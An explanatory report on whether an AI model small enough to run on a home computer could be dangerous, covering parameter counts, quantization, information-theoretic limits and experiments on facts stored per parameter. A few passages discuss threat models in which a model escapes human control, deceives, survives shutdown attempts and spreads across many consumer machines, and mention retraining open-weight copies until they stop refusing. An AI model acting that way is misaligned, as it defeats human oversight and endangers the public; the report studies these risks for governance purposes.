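# Could a small AI system be capable enough to be dangerous?

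## What is being asked, and how the size of an AI system is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems of the kind behind chatbots are neural networks, programs that pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. The largest models have a trillion or more and run on specialized chips in data centers, while others have a few billion and run on a laptop. The question is whether a model small enough for one ordinary computer could be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, or whether it would have too few parameters to hold the information it needs.

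The answer matters because the size of a model limits who can run it. A model with 27 billion parameters compresses to a file of about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick and takes about 18 minutes to download over a 100-megabit home connection. If a model of that size were dangerous, millions of people could copy and run it, and nobody could get the copies back. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about all open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download. Hosting sites can take such a model down, but copies stay in circulation, and a user can retrain a copy until it no longer refuses harmful requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem for this reason.

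A trillion-parameter file is also easy to copy, given a big enough disk, but it is hard to run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, since running and retraining these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Suppliers who rent out that computing power can also notice the activity and cut it off.

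Much AI regulation relies on this barrier. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers only models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25. Such rules assume that powerful models need large, expensive clusters of chips, which regulators can find and count. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, calls this assumption "Big Compute". Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, argues that such rules leave serious gaps in the regulation of small models. California's legislators partly acknowledge this in the statute, which includes a finding that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future. A forum post, *Is it possible to prevent AGI*, argues that if a home computer can run artificial general intelligence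 (AGI, a system that matches people at nearly all mental work), then the hardware is already everywhere, and preventing AGI would require restricting research as well as chips.

### From parameters to gigabytes

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a byte is eight bits. Developers commonly publish models with 16 bits for each parameter, which allows 65,536 values. Quantization means storing each parameter in fewer bits. At 4 bits only 16 values are possible, so each parameter is rounded to the nearest one. This makes the file a quarter of the size, but the model loses some accuracy. The memory a model needs, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits for each, divided by eight.

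| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 14 MB | 3.5 MB | Any phone, at either precision |
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 0.5 GB | A recent phone or an ordinary laptop |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | At 16 bits, one 80 GB data-center chip or a desktop with unusually large memory; at 4 bits, a good gaming PC |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | At 16 bits, four servers with eight 80 GB chips each; at 4 bits, one such server |

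These figures cover only the parameters. A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and longer text takes more. Quantized files also store some extra numbers, usually a scale factor for each small block of parameters. A 13.5 GB model therefore leaves little spare memory on a 16 GB graphics card but plenty on a 32 GB one. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB according to the conference site AI Engineer (2026), and the research group Epoch AI puts its price at under $2,500.

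A compact model has parameters that fit on a single consumer machine. In late 2026 that means up to about 40 billion parameters, the limit Epoch AI uses for the RTX 5090. At 4 bits each, 40 billion parameters take up 20 GB. Puri sets the limit at 30 billion. Kembery gives no number and calls a model small if it falls outside the rules for frontier systems and is cheap enough for far more people to build and run. Any fixed number will become outdated as home computers improve.

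The size of the file also limits how much information the model can contain. A model with 27 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each can hold at most 108 billion bits of information, however it is trained. Two models of equal size can still differ widely in information density, which is the amount of usable information a system holds per parameter or per byte.

A parameter count alone can mislead, most obviously for a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parameters to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). Epoch AI's list of models for consumer graphics cards includes Qwen3 30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which has about 31 billion parameters, of which roughly 3 billion are active at a time. The machine still has to store all 31 billion, since any of them may be needed for the next token, so the total count is the one to use when judging what fits on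 a machine. Having fewer active parameters makes the model faster, because the chip must read every active parameter from memory for each token. If the active parameters take up 13.5 GB, a card that reads 1,000 GB a second can read them about 74 times a second, which limits it to about 74 tokens a second when it writes one token at a time. With 3 billion active parameters at 4 bits each, it reads only 1.5 GB per token, and the limit rises about ninefold.

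Distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the answers of a larger "teacher" model, often along with the teacher's written reasoning. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, another model on Epoch AI's list, is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's much larger R1. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation can spread advanced abilities quickly but cannot directly surpass the best existing models, because it needs a teacher.

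Test-time computation is computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or produce many answers for some other check to choose from. These methods add no parameters, but they use more time and electricity, which the owner of a home computer may have plenty of. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that methods like these can change a model's risk dramatically without any further training, so thresholds on training computation do not capture the change. These methods also make it harder to say what a model of a given size can do. Elicitation is researchers' term for getting the best performance a model can give, whether by prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. A test with poor elicitation will understate what the model can do.

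### Running, training and discovering

People who argue about small AI systems often don't distinguish between how small a system can be when it runs, how much computation it takes to train, and how hard it is to discover. A system could be small when it runs but still take a lot of computation to train or be hard to discover.

To run a model, a machine needs enough memory to hold it and enough speed to produce answers in useful time. A slower machine produces the same answers, but later. Training is far more demanding. Bengio and colleagues describe initial training runs that occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

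Compact models take much less computation to train than that, though still far more than a hobbyist could pay for. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. For 27 billion parameters and, say, 15 trillion tokens, that is about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the European threshold and about a fortieth of the Californian one. Adapting an existing model takes even less computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, at typically less than 1% of the original computation.

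Discovery is the search for a design and a training method that work at all. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, expects the developers who spend most on computation to reach a new ability first, and smaller companies to reach it later, as training becomes more efficient. By then the smaller companies know that the ability is achievable, and they may have a large model to distill from. A dangerous small model could therefore run on a gaming PC even if it resulted from years of work in the world's biggest data centers.

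*Foom & Doom 1* recalls the "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, common in discussions a decade or two ago, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that improves itself to superhuman level within days, weeks or months. In this scenario, the team, its computing power and the finished system are all small. Someone can reject it because they think discovery takes enormous resources, and still think the finished system would fit in a basement. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that a gaming graphics card is probably enough to run a human-level system, and treats training as a separate question.

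Whether a small AI system could be dangerous is primarily a question about running the system, so it concerns what is possible at a given size. We can only partly answer it by looking at existing models. One small model with a dangerous ability would prove that its size is enough. Failing to find the ability in many other small models would be much weaker evidence, because a better training method might later produce it with the same number of parameters. Proving that a size can never be enough would require an argument that covers models nobody has built yet.

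### What counts as a serious risk

In this report, a serious risk means a real chance of mass casualties, major damage to vital systems such as power or water, or lasting loss of human control over AI. Ordinary crime falls outside this definition, however much it costs in total. For a legal comparison, SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost to business email scams in 2023, but that total doesn't meet the SB 53 threshold because it was spread over a great many separate frauds.

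Such an outcome could happen in two ways. People could misuse a model, for instance to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or the model itself could act against human control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Both can happen together, since a person might deliberately set a model to escape control.

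Small size increases the risk of both misuse and a model evading control. More people can run a small model, and they can do so on machines where no company sees their requests. A model that evades control also needs somewhere to run. If it fits on a gaming PC, it could run on millions of machines, whereas a trillion-parameter model would have to find and keep access to a server full of data-center chips.

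The smallest dangerous size may well differ between the routes. A human attacker brings goals, money, hands and persistence, so the model only has to supply what the attacker lacks, whereas a model acting alone has to supply nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues say it would need a combination of abilities, including deception, awareness of its own situation, long stretches of autonomous work and the ability to survive attempts at shutdown. This probably takes a larger model than most misuse does, though that is a guess about today's methods. The size will also vary by task within each route, because finding a software flaw and troubleshooting a failed laboratory procedure require different abilities.

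*Sizes of superintelligence*, a short forum post by the writer Alexey Turchin, divides "superintelligence" into seven levels. The lowest is merely above human level, the second is "Google size", the third does a century of humanity's work in a year, and the highest are fantastical. Turchin places risks to human existence between the second and third levels, and says each level needs a minimum of code, memory and energy. An AI that had just escaped onto the internet would fall between the first and second levels and be short of computing resources. The post gives no figures or derivation, so it cannot establish the minimum size of a dangerous system. Its levels are still a useful alternative to a single threshold for "dangerous AI". It also distinguishes code, memory and energy requirements, which a parameter count does not. Some dangers may require a thousand copies of a compact model, which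 need no more code than one copy but a thousand times the memory and energy to run at once.

### Facts and skills

A capable system needs both factual knowledge and procedural skill. Factual knowledge consists of particular facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as the name of Burkina Faso's capital, Ouagadougou. A model must either store these facts or look them up. Procedural skill covers reasoning, planning, writing code and following instructions, as well as tasks like adding two numbers. A table with the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 9,999 would have 100 million entries, but the rule for adding digit by digit and carrying takes a few lines and also works on numbers outside the table.

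Each fact a model learns takes up some storage, so a model's storage limits how many facts it can hold. It is much less clear that skills are limited in the same way, and much of the disagreement over small models stems from this uncertainty.

A small model can also make up for missing facts by searching a disk or the internet while it works, provided it is skilled enough to choose what to search for and recognize useful results. Publicly accessible facts also count for less under SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from sources other than AI models. But many useful facts are not public, or are hard to find without knowing that they exist, and most dangerous work requires both facts and skill. Someone breaking into a computer network, for example, has to know the quirks of particular software and find a way through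 an unfamiliar system.

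## What mathematics proves about the smallest possible size

A model with N parameters of b bits each has 2^(Nb) possible parameter settings. If the code that runs the model is fixed, each setting produces one behavior, meaning one way of responding to every possible input, so the model has at most 2^(Nb) possible behaviors. Training only chooses among these settings, so no training method can store more than Nb bits of information in the parameters.

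A model with two parameters of 2 bits each has 4 bits in total, so it has 16 possible settings. Suppose it has to memorize the answers to five yes-or-no questions, and the answers were chosen by coin flips. There are 32 possible answer sheets, so at least half of them match no setting, whatever the model's design. The same limit applies to large models. A random ten-digit number takes about 33.2 bits, so a model with 27 billion parameters at 4 bits each could memorize at most 3.25 billion such numbers, with no room left for anything else.

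### Counting what a network can compute

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) applies this kind of counting to computation. The paper is about features, the properties of an input that a network detects, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. A network can detect far more features than it has neurons (the units that each compute one number) by representing each feature as a pattern across many neurons, which researchers call superposition. This works because only a few features are active at a time. The number of features a network can represent grows exponentially with its number of neurons. If the number of new features it could compute from old ones grew as fast, a tiny network could have an enormous range of skills.

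Adler and Shavit proved that computing features requires a much larger network. In their basic task, a network receives many yes-or-no inputs, and each of its m' outputs indicates whether a particular pair of inputs is on. A single network design must be able to handle every version of the task, given suitable parameters. The same m' pairs can be assigned to the outputs in m'! different orders (m'! is m' × (m' − 1) × ... × 1), and each order needs different parameter values. The parameters therefore need about log₂(m'!) bits, which grows in proportion to m' log m'. If the network's layers are n neurons wide, with n² parameters each, then n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. A network that is allowed to be wrong on a tenth of the inputs still needs roughly four-fifths as many bits.

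For a million features, the formula gives 18.5 million bits. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter has 108 billion bits, which would allow about 3.6 billion features. Adler and Shavit cite a study that identified about 12 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. The researchers thought this count was probably orders of magnitude too low. The 27-billion-parameter model would have room for 300 times those 12 million features, so it could match Sonnet if the study missed 99% of Sonnet's features, but not if it missed 99.9%. The comparison is loose because real features are not just pairs of inputs in a fixed order. When the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the minimum that Adler and Shavit can prove is lower.

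They also designed networks that come close to the minimum, with on the order of m' log² m' parameters. These hand-built networks show what is possible at a given size, but ordinary training might never find them. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has proved that gradient training, the usual method, which adjusts parameters in small steps to reduce errors, finds such designs.

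A bigger obstacle to using these results against small models is that they apply to a design that has to cover a whole family of behaviors. Adler and Shavit stress that the results set no minimum for any single member of the family. Most of the m'! orders need a long description, for example, but "numerical order" takes two words. Adler and Shavit also sketch, but don't prove, a possible extension to language models. If each reshuffling of an r-word training text produced a clearly different model, the parameters would need on the order of r log r bits. Even if this were true, nearly all of the reshuffled texts are gibberish, and a minimum that holds for most of them need not hold for the one that makes sense.

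### The shortest program for one behavior

The Kolmogorov complexity of a single object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros and the first million binary digits of pi both have low complexity, because short programs can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far too few short programs to produce all the possible results. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most the length of a translator between the two languages. Running time doesn't count, so a program that takes a billion years is as good as one that takes a second.

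In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used this measure to work out how complex a general predictor has to be. He pointed out that any system that chooses actions has to predict their results, so limits on prediction also limit such systems. A predictor here is a program that reads the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Legg gave it unlimited time, memory and data, so any remaining limits come from the program itself.

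The proof starts by running any predictor and writing down the opposite of each guess. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong. But the sequence is about as simple as the predictor, because a program for it consists of the predictor plus a few lines that flip each guess. If those lines take 100 bits, a 1,000-bit predictor fails on a sequence with a complexity of at most 1,100 bits.

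Suppose a predictor learns every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. It fails on its own opposite sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. The sequence is at most 100 bits more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity must be above n − 100. This is Legg's Theorem 4.3. It means that a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to a million bits must itself contain nearly a million bits.

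Legg's Lemma 4.2 shows that a predictor of about this size exists. The predictor runs every program of up to n bits side by side and copies the next digit from one whose output matches the sequence so far. Many of these programs get stuck, and no general method can tell a stuck program from a slow one, so the predictor stores the number of programs that will keep producing digits forever. Once that many programs have produced enough digits, it can stop waiting for the rest. Storing the number takes about n bits, plus a small amount that grows with the logarithm of n.

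So this predictor uses nearly all of its bits to determine when to stop waiting. It doesn't need those bits for sequences that don't take extremely long to compute. Legg's Lemma 6.2 describes one small predictor, of fixed size, that learns every sequence whose nth digit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. The sequences that require a complex predictor are, in Legg's words, "practically impossible to compute". The regularities that matter for science or hacking are probably much easier to compute, so the theorem sets no large minimum size for predicting them.

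The small predictor is far too slow to use, though. After 100 digits it has to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or about 6 × 10^60 steps in total. Legg notes that the theorem still holds if complexity takes running time into account, since flipping a digit takes almost no computation. A predictor that is both small and fast will therefore fail on some sequence that is about as simple and as quick to compute as the predictor.

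A small program can still learn other sequences that are far more complex than it is (Lemma 3.2). A program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, even if the first billion digits are random. A slightly longer program that looks for repetition learns any repeating sequence, even if the repeated block is a billion random digits long, because it can read the block from the data instead of containing it. Similarly, a small model with a search engine can look up information that it doesn't contain.

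### What Legg's theorem means for a dangerous system

Legg's theorem is about learning all sequences up to complexity n, but a dangerous system only has to deal with the regularities of one world, and nobody knows how complex those are. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky guesses that the laws of physics would take about 500 bits. With unlimited computing power, a program of that length could generate the entire universe. A program that printed only the Earth would have to be much longer, because it would also need to specify where in the universe to look. The 500-bit figure has no derivation, but the example shows how general rules can be short while particular facts take up a lot of space. Skills and factual knowledge differ in the same way.

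Yudkowsky also warns against assuming the converse of this kind of theorem. If solving every problem up to complexity N requires a complexity of about N, that limits what a simple system can do. It doesn't follow that a more complex system can do more, since adding random bits to a program makes it more complex without making it more capable.

The sequence that defeats a given predictor is also very contrived, because producing it requires running the predictor and then doing the opposite of what it predicts. Viruses and power grids don't do this. A human defender with a copy of the model could do it in principle, which is a small point in favor of models that anyone can download.

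### Tiny machines that can compute anything

Other results seem to show that almost no size is too small. A Turing machine is a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation if its tape starts with a description of that computation. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) gives the full table for a universal machine with 15 states and 2 symbols. Each of the table's 30 entries needs 1 bit for the symbol to write, 1 for the direction to move and 4 for the next state, so the table fits in 180 bits, or about 23 bytes.

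Schuurmans then had Flan-U-PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, follow this table one prompt at a time while a simple outside program stored the tape. Together, the model and the program formed a universal computer, although the model only had to apply the 23-byte table correctly.

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can carry out any computation on its own with a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision, if its context window is long enough for the task. The context window is the stretch of text the model can read at once, and in real models its length is fixed. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a single transformer with fixed precision can't carry out every computation, because it can't do arithmetic on numbers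 of unlimited length.

Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that the power of a fixed model depends mostly on how the software around it handles text that no longer fits in the context window. If the software replaces old text with short summaries, the system has a fixed amount of memory and can't even check sums of arbitrary length. If it instead keeps the text in a queue, adding each new token at the end and removing one from the front, the memory grows with the length of the input. A model that reads just two tokens at a time can then perform any computation that fits in that memory. This result builds on one from *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024). If the model can freely read and write an outside memory, the system is universal. Cui and colleagues add that a model may be unable to learn a computation it could perform in principle.

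None of this makes a 23-byte machine dangerous. It does nothing interesting until someone puts a program on its tape, and the program takes up space too. If the machine is to design a pathogen, all the necessary biology has to be on the tape. But a home computer has plenty of storage to serve as tape. A 2-terabyte disk holds 16 trillion bits, about 150 times as many as a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. So a model that can make good use of the disk is not limited to the information its parameters can hold.

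### Short programs that grow, and the price in time

The forum post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* guesses that 64 KiB (65,536 bytes) of machine code would be more than enough to hold both a program that trains and runs a transformer and a simple simulation of classical physics. The author suspects that an unsafe AGI would need a similar amount of code. The guess isn't based on a worked-out program, but the part about transformers is plausible because a transformer repeats a few kinds of arithmetic a huge number of times.

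The claim is about the length of the code, and it assumes a large, fast computer. According to the post, the Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982 with 64 KiB of memory, is almost certainly safe. A plain list of 10,000 English words takes 75,880 bytes, so it wouldn't fit in that memory. A 64 KiB training program becomes dangerous only after it has grown into something much bigger, which the computer must then have room for. Most of what the program gains as it grows comes from trillions of words of training text, which are not part of the 64 KiB either.

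A system can also grow without any such text. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, which reached superhuman skill at board games by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules and the training method are simple to describe, yet the trained networks are large. The networks' Kolmogorov complexity is low because a short program could recreate them by repeating the training. Repeating it before every move would be impractical, so the network has to be stored.

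Finzi and colleagues demonstrated this trade between program length and computation with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update together according to one simple rule. They trained some transformers to predict the row many steps later directly, and let others work through the steps in between. With a small computing budget, the direct models did better. They seem to have learned a growing collection of moving patterns and what happens when these collide, which takes a long description. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step models suddenly did better with a much shorter description, probably because they had found the simple rule and applied it repeatedly. The researchers caution that models can rarely find such a simple rule in natural data, where they expect more computation to reveal more structure that a model has to store.

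A computation can also use less working memory by running longer. In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, Williams (2025) proved that any computation of t steps on a standard kind of Turing machine can be done with memory on the order of √(t log t). The best previous result, from 50 years earlier, was t/log t. For a trillion steps, leaving out constant factors, this reduces the required memory from about 25 billion cells to about 6 million. The theorem puts no useful limit on how long the low-memory version takes.

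These trades can make a task take far longer. In Li and Wang's construction, the transformer has to write roughly as many tokens as the number of steps multiplied by the number of memory cells. A task with a million steps and a million cells would take about a trillion tokens. At 74 tokens a second, the speed limit worked out earlier for a 13.5 GB model on a gaming card, that is more than 400 years. An ordinary program could do a million steps in about a millisecond, so it would be much faster for the model to write the program and run it.

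Li and Wang also mention that a fixed transformer could run Levin's universal search, a method that tries all possible programs and gives the shorter ones more time. For problems with checkable solutions, it is as fast as the best possible program, apart from a constant factor. But this factor roughly doubles with every bit of the best program's length, so for a 1,000-bit program it is about 10^301.

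A system can therefore use extra time to work out results instead of storing them, though this often takes absurdly long. It can't work out factual knowledge, such as the name Ouagadougou, however long it runs.

### Why nobody can certify a large minimum size

It would be reassuring to have a proof that no program under, say, 100 gigabytes could do what some dangerous trillion-parameter model does. A counting argument shows that most behaviors with long descriptions have no short ones. But the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that, above a certain length, nobody can prove that a particular object has no description shorter than that length.

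Suppose we could prove from our axioms that some particular string has a complexity of more than a million bits. Then we could write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first one that proves such a statement about any string, and prints that string. The program has to contain the axioms, a proof checker and the number one million, which might take 10,000 bits. A 10,000-bit program would then print a string that no program under a million bits can print. That is a contradiction, so if the axioms are consistent, no such proof exists.

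Legg applied the same argument to predictors. For every n, some predictors can learn every sequence up to complexity n, but above some value of n, nobody can prove that any specific predictor does so. Legg puts this threshold at around 1,000 bits (125 bytes) for reasonable choices of axioms and machine, far below the size of any useful model.

Chaitin's theorem assumes that programs can run forever. With a fixed limit on memory and time, someone could in principle test every smaller program to see whether any of them can do the same task. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* makes the related point that we can prove things about finite computers that we can't prove about Turing machines with endless tape. A model with 27 billion parameters at 4 bits each has 2^(108 billion) possible settings to test, a number with about 32.5 billion digits.

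Researchers can measure how much a network stores by training it on facts invented by flipping coins. By the counting argument, if they invent a list of a million such facts, there is less than a one-in-a-thousand chance that any program more than ten bits shorter than the list can describe it, though nobody can prove that a particular list has no short description. The researchers can then check how much of the list the network has learned and calculate how many bits it must be storing per parameter. This method doesn't work for skills such as planning or writing code, because they aren't random and nobody knows how short their shortest descriptions are.

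## Experiments on how many facts fit in a parameter

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much information language models can store by training them on biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, picking each at random from a fixed list. The list of universities has 300 entries, so recording a person's university takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. Recording everything about a person except the name takes 47.6 bits. The program then wrote a short English biography of each person, choosing among 50 sentence templates for each fact and shuffling the sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on these biographies alone, using datasets of 10,000 to 10 million people.

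The researchers measured the probability a model gave to each correct answer, because counting correct answers would miss partial knowledge. A model that has learned nothing gives the right university a probability of 1 in 300. If training raises this to 1 in 30, the model has gained 3.3 bits of information. If training makes the model certain, it has gained all 8.2 bits. The parameters must contain at least the total of these gains for all the people, plus a few bits for each name.

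When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models of every size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. The shape of the network made little difference. A mixture of experts stored only 1.3 times less per parameter, although it used under 9% of its parameters for each token. Running the same layers several times, called looping, leaves storage unchanged because it adds no parameters.

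Training mattered much more. When each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. Wording also mattered. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned their models on questions about half the people, then tested them on the other half. The models could answer these questions if they had seen each biography in more than one wording, but those that had seen only one wording could answer almost none, even though they could recite the text.

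These models used 16-bit parameters. Rounding them to 8 bits after training had almost no effect on capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. This matters for home computers, where 4-bit models are common. A 13.5 GB file can hold 27 billion parameters at 4 bits, which would store about 19 billion bits of facts, or 13.5 billion parameters at 8 bits, which would store 27 billion bits. If only facts mattered, the model with fewer parameters would be better. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one rounding method, though, and suggest that training a model with the rounding in mind may preserve more.

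They also tested the effect of mixing useful text with junk. For every useful token, the models were trained on seven tokens about a very large number of other people, each of whom appeared too rarely to learn. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for those facts fell as much as 20-fold, to about 0.05 bits per parameter. Longer training recovered most of the loss, as did starting each useful text with a marker similar to a website's name, which reduced the loss to twofold. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm. A developer who wants a small model to store facts about a subject can therefore gain a lot by cleaning and labeling the training text.

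### Why another experiment found 3.6 bits

A model that gives the right value for 2^100 may have memorized it or worked it out. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses compression to separate the two. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits someone with the model needs to store the text. Some of this saving comes from general patterns, such as grammar, and a reference model that has learned those patterns gives that part of the saving too. Any further saving must come from memorizing the particular text.

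Random text has no general patterns to learn, so anything a model stores about it is memorized. Morris and colleagues used strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 704 bits per string. They trained models on larger and larger sets of strings until the amount stored stopped rising. A model with 6.9 million parameters leveled off at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 complete strings. Their overall estimate is 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. They trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, but the capacity measurements come from models with at most about 20 million. They used the largest models to test whether an outsider can tell if a text was in the training data.

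With real text, the models memorized until they reached capacity. As the dataset grew past that point, they memorized less of it and became better at predicting new text. Morris and colleagues mention a theory that a model without room for every example has to store what the examples have in common. If so, limited storage may push a model toward general rules.

The two estimates differ partly in what they count. The random-string estimate counts every token, and the model has nothing else to learn. The biography estimate counts only the names and facts, but the model also needs parameters for English sentences and for recognizing a fact in many wordings. Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer. They used a million training steps with 2,048 strings each, so the 6.9-million-parameter model was trained on each string about 57,000 times when the dataset was just large enough to fill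 it.

A newer experiment suggests that these differences don't explain the whole gap. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) replaced English text with three-token facts, like "Paris, capital of, France" but with the third token chosen at random. They showed the models each fact up to 40,000 times, tuned the training settings thoroughly and looked for the smallest model that got every fact right. They still found only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all but their smallest datasets. So about 2 bits per parameter looks like the better figure for facts that a model has to recall from a cue, and it is unclear what explains the rest of the gap.

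Basareh and colleagues' main claim is that the number of facts a network can memorize grows exponentially with its width. That sounds much better for small models, but it leaves out the embedding table, which holds a separate row of parameters for every person, place or thing. In the largest test, with 49,920 facts about 16,640 things, the network was only 19 numbers wide, but the table held 99% of its roughly 321,000 parameters. When they stored 9,216 facts about just 96 things, the table was much smaller, but the network had to be more than seven times as wide as for 9,216 facts about 9,216 things. Including the table, this wider network stored about 1.8 bits per parameter.

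Theoretical results are similar. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves that part of a transformer can store F facts with on the order of F log F parameters. Picking out one of F things takes log₂ F bits, so this is a constant number of bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues cite a theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato in which the number of parameters needed is roughly the square root of the number of facts. A million yes-or-no facts would then take about a thousand parameters, but by the counting limit each parameter would need about a thousand bits. The theorem therefore doesn't get around the limit on file size.

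### When there are more facts than room

A model that runs out of room can still store facts approximately. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculate how often it must then be wrong. In their setup, every question has K possible answers, and chance decides which one is right. The system has seen M facts and has B bits to store them in, so it has B/M bits per fact. Perfect recall takes log₂ K bits per fact. With less than that, the lowest possible error rate D is the solution of

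log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1) = B/M,

where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). The two subtracted terms are the bits the system saves by getting a fraction D of the facts wrong. On questions it has never seen, it can only guess, and it is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K.

For example, a fact with ten possible answers takes 3.32 bits to store, so 160 bits are enough for 48 facts. With 50 facts, the system must get at least 1% wrong, and with 500 it must get at least 65% wrong. Guessing all 500 would give an error rate of 90%, and storing 48 perfectly and guessing the rest would give 81%. Storing partial information about every fact therefore produces the fewest errors overall, but it leaves no fact reliable. Someone who needs particular facts to be right would want the system to store those and ignore the others.

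The calculation also shows how reasoning saves space. If ten answers follow from one underlying fact, the system only needs to store that fact and the rule for deriving the answers.

Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real models. They taught Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to match random names with random digits, training only a small set of added parameters called an adapter. With their smallest adapter, the error rate rose from 5% for 512 facts to 88% for 28,672. With the largest, it rose from 2% to 71%. In a separate test with 8,192 questions, the error rate was 45% when every answer was independent and 9% when each underlying fact determined about ten of the answers.

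This is the predicted pattern, but the storage limit is probably not the cause. The 28,672 digits take up only about 95,000 bits, while even the smallest adapter, with about 3 million parameters, could hold about 6 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. Each fact appeared only 20 times in training, so short training is a likelier explanation. Wang and colleagues call adapter size only a stand-in for memory and warn against reading B as a parameter count. They also note that real facts are not random, that the formula is exact only for very large numbers of facts, and that it leaves out the memory needed to tell which questions the system has stored answers to.

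### How much room a library needs

Suppose a model has to store 1,000 technical books of 100,000 words each. Well-compressed text takes about 6 bits per word, or roughly 1 bit per character, so the 100 million words take up 600 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that requires 300 million parameters, about 1% of a 27-billion-parameter model. The model also needs parameters for English itself, since compressing text this well requires a good model of the language. The number of parameters needed also depends on how the model is trained.

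| Conditions | Bits per parameter | Parameters for the library |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings, very long training | 3.6 | 170 million |
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 300 million |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 600 million |
| Seen 1,000 times, then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 860 million |
| Seen 100 times, among seven times as much junk | 0.05 | 12 billion |

Even under the worst of these conditions, the library fits in a compact model, though it would take up nearly half of a 27-billion-parameter model.

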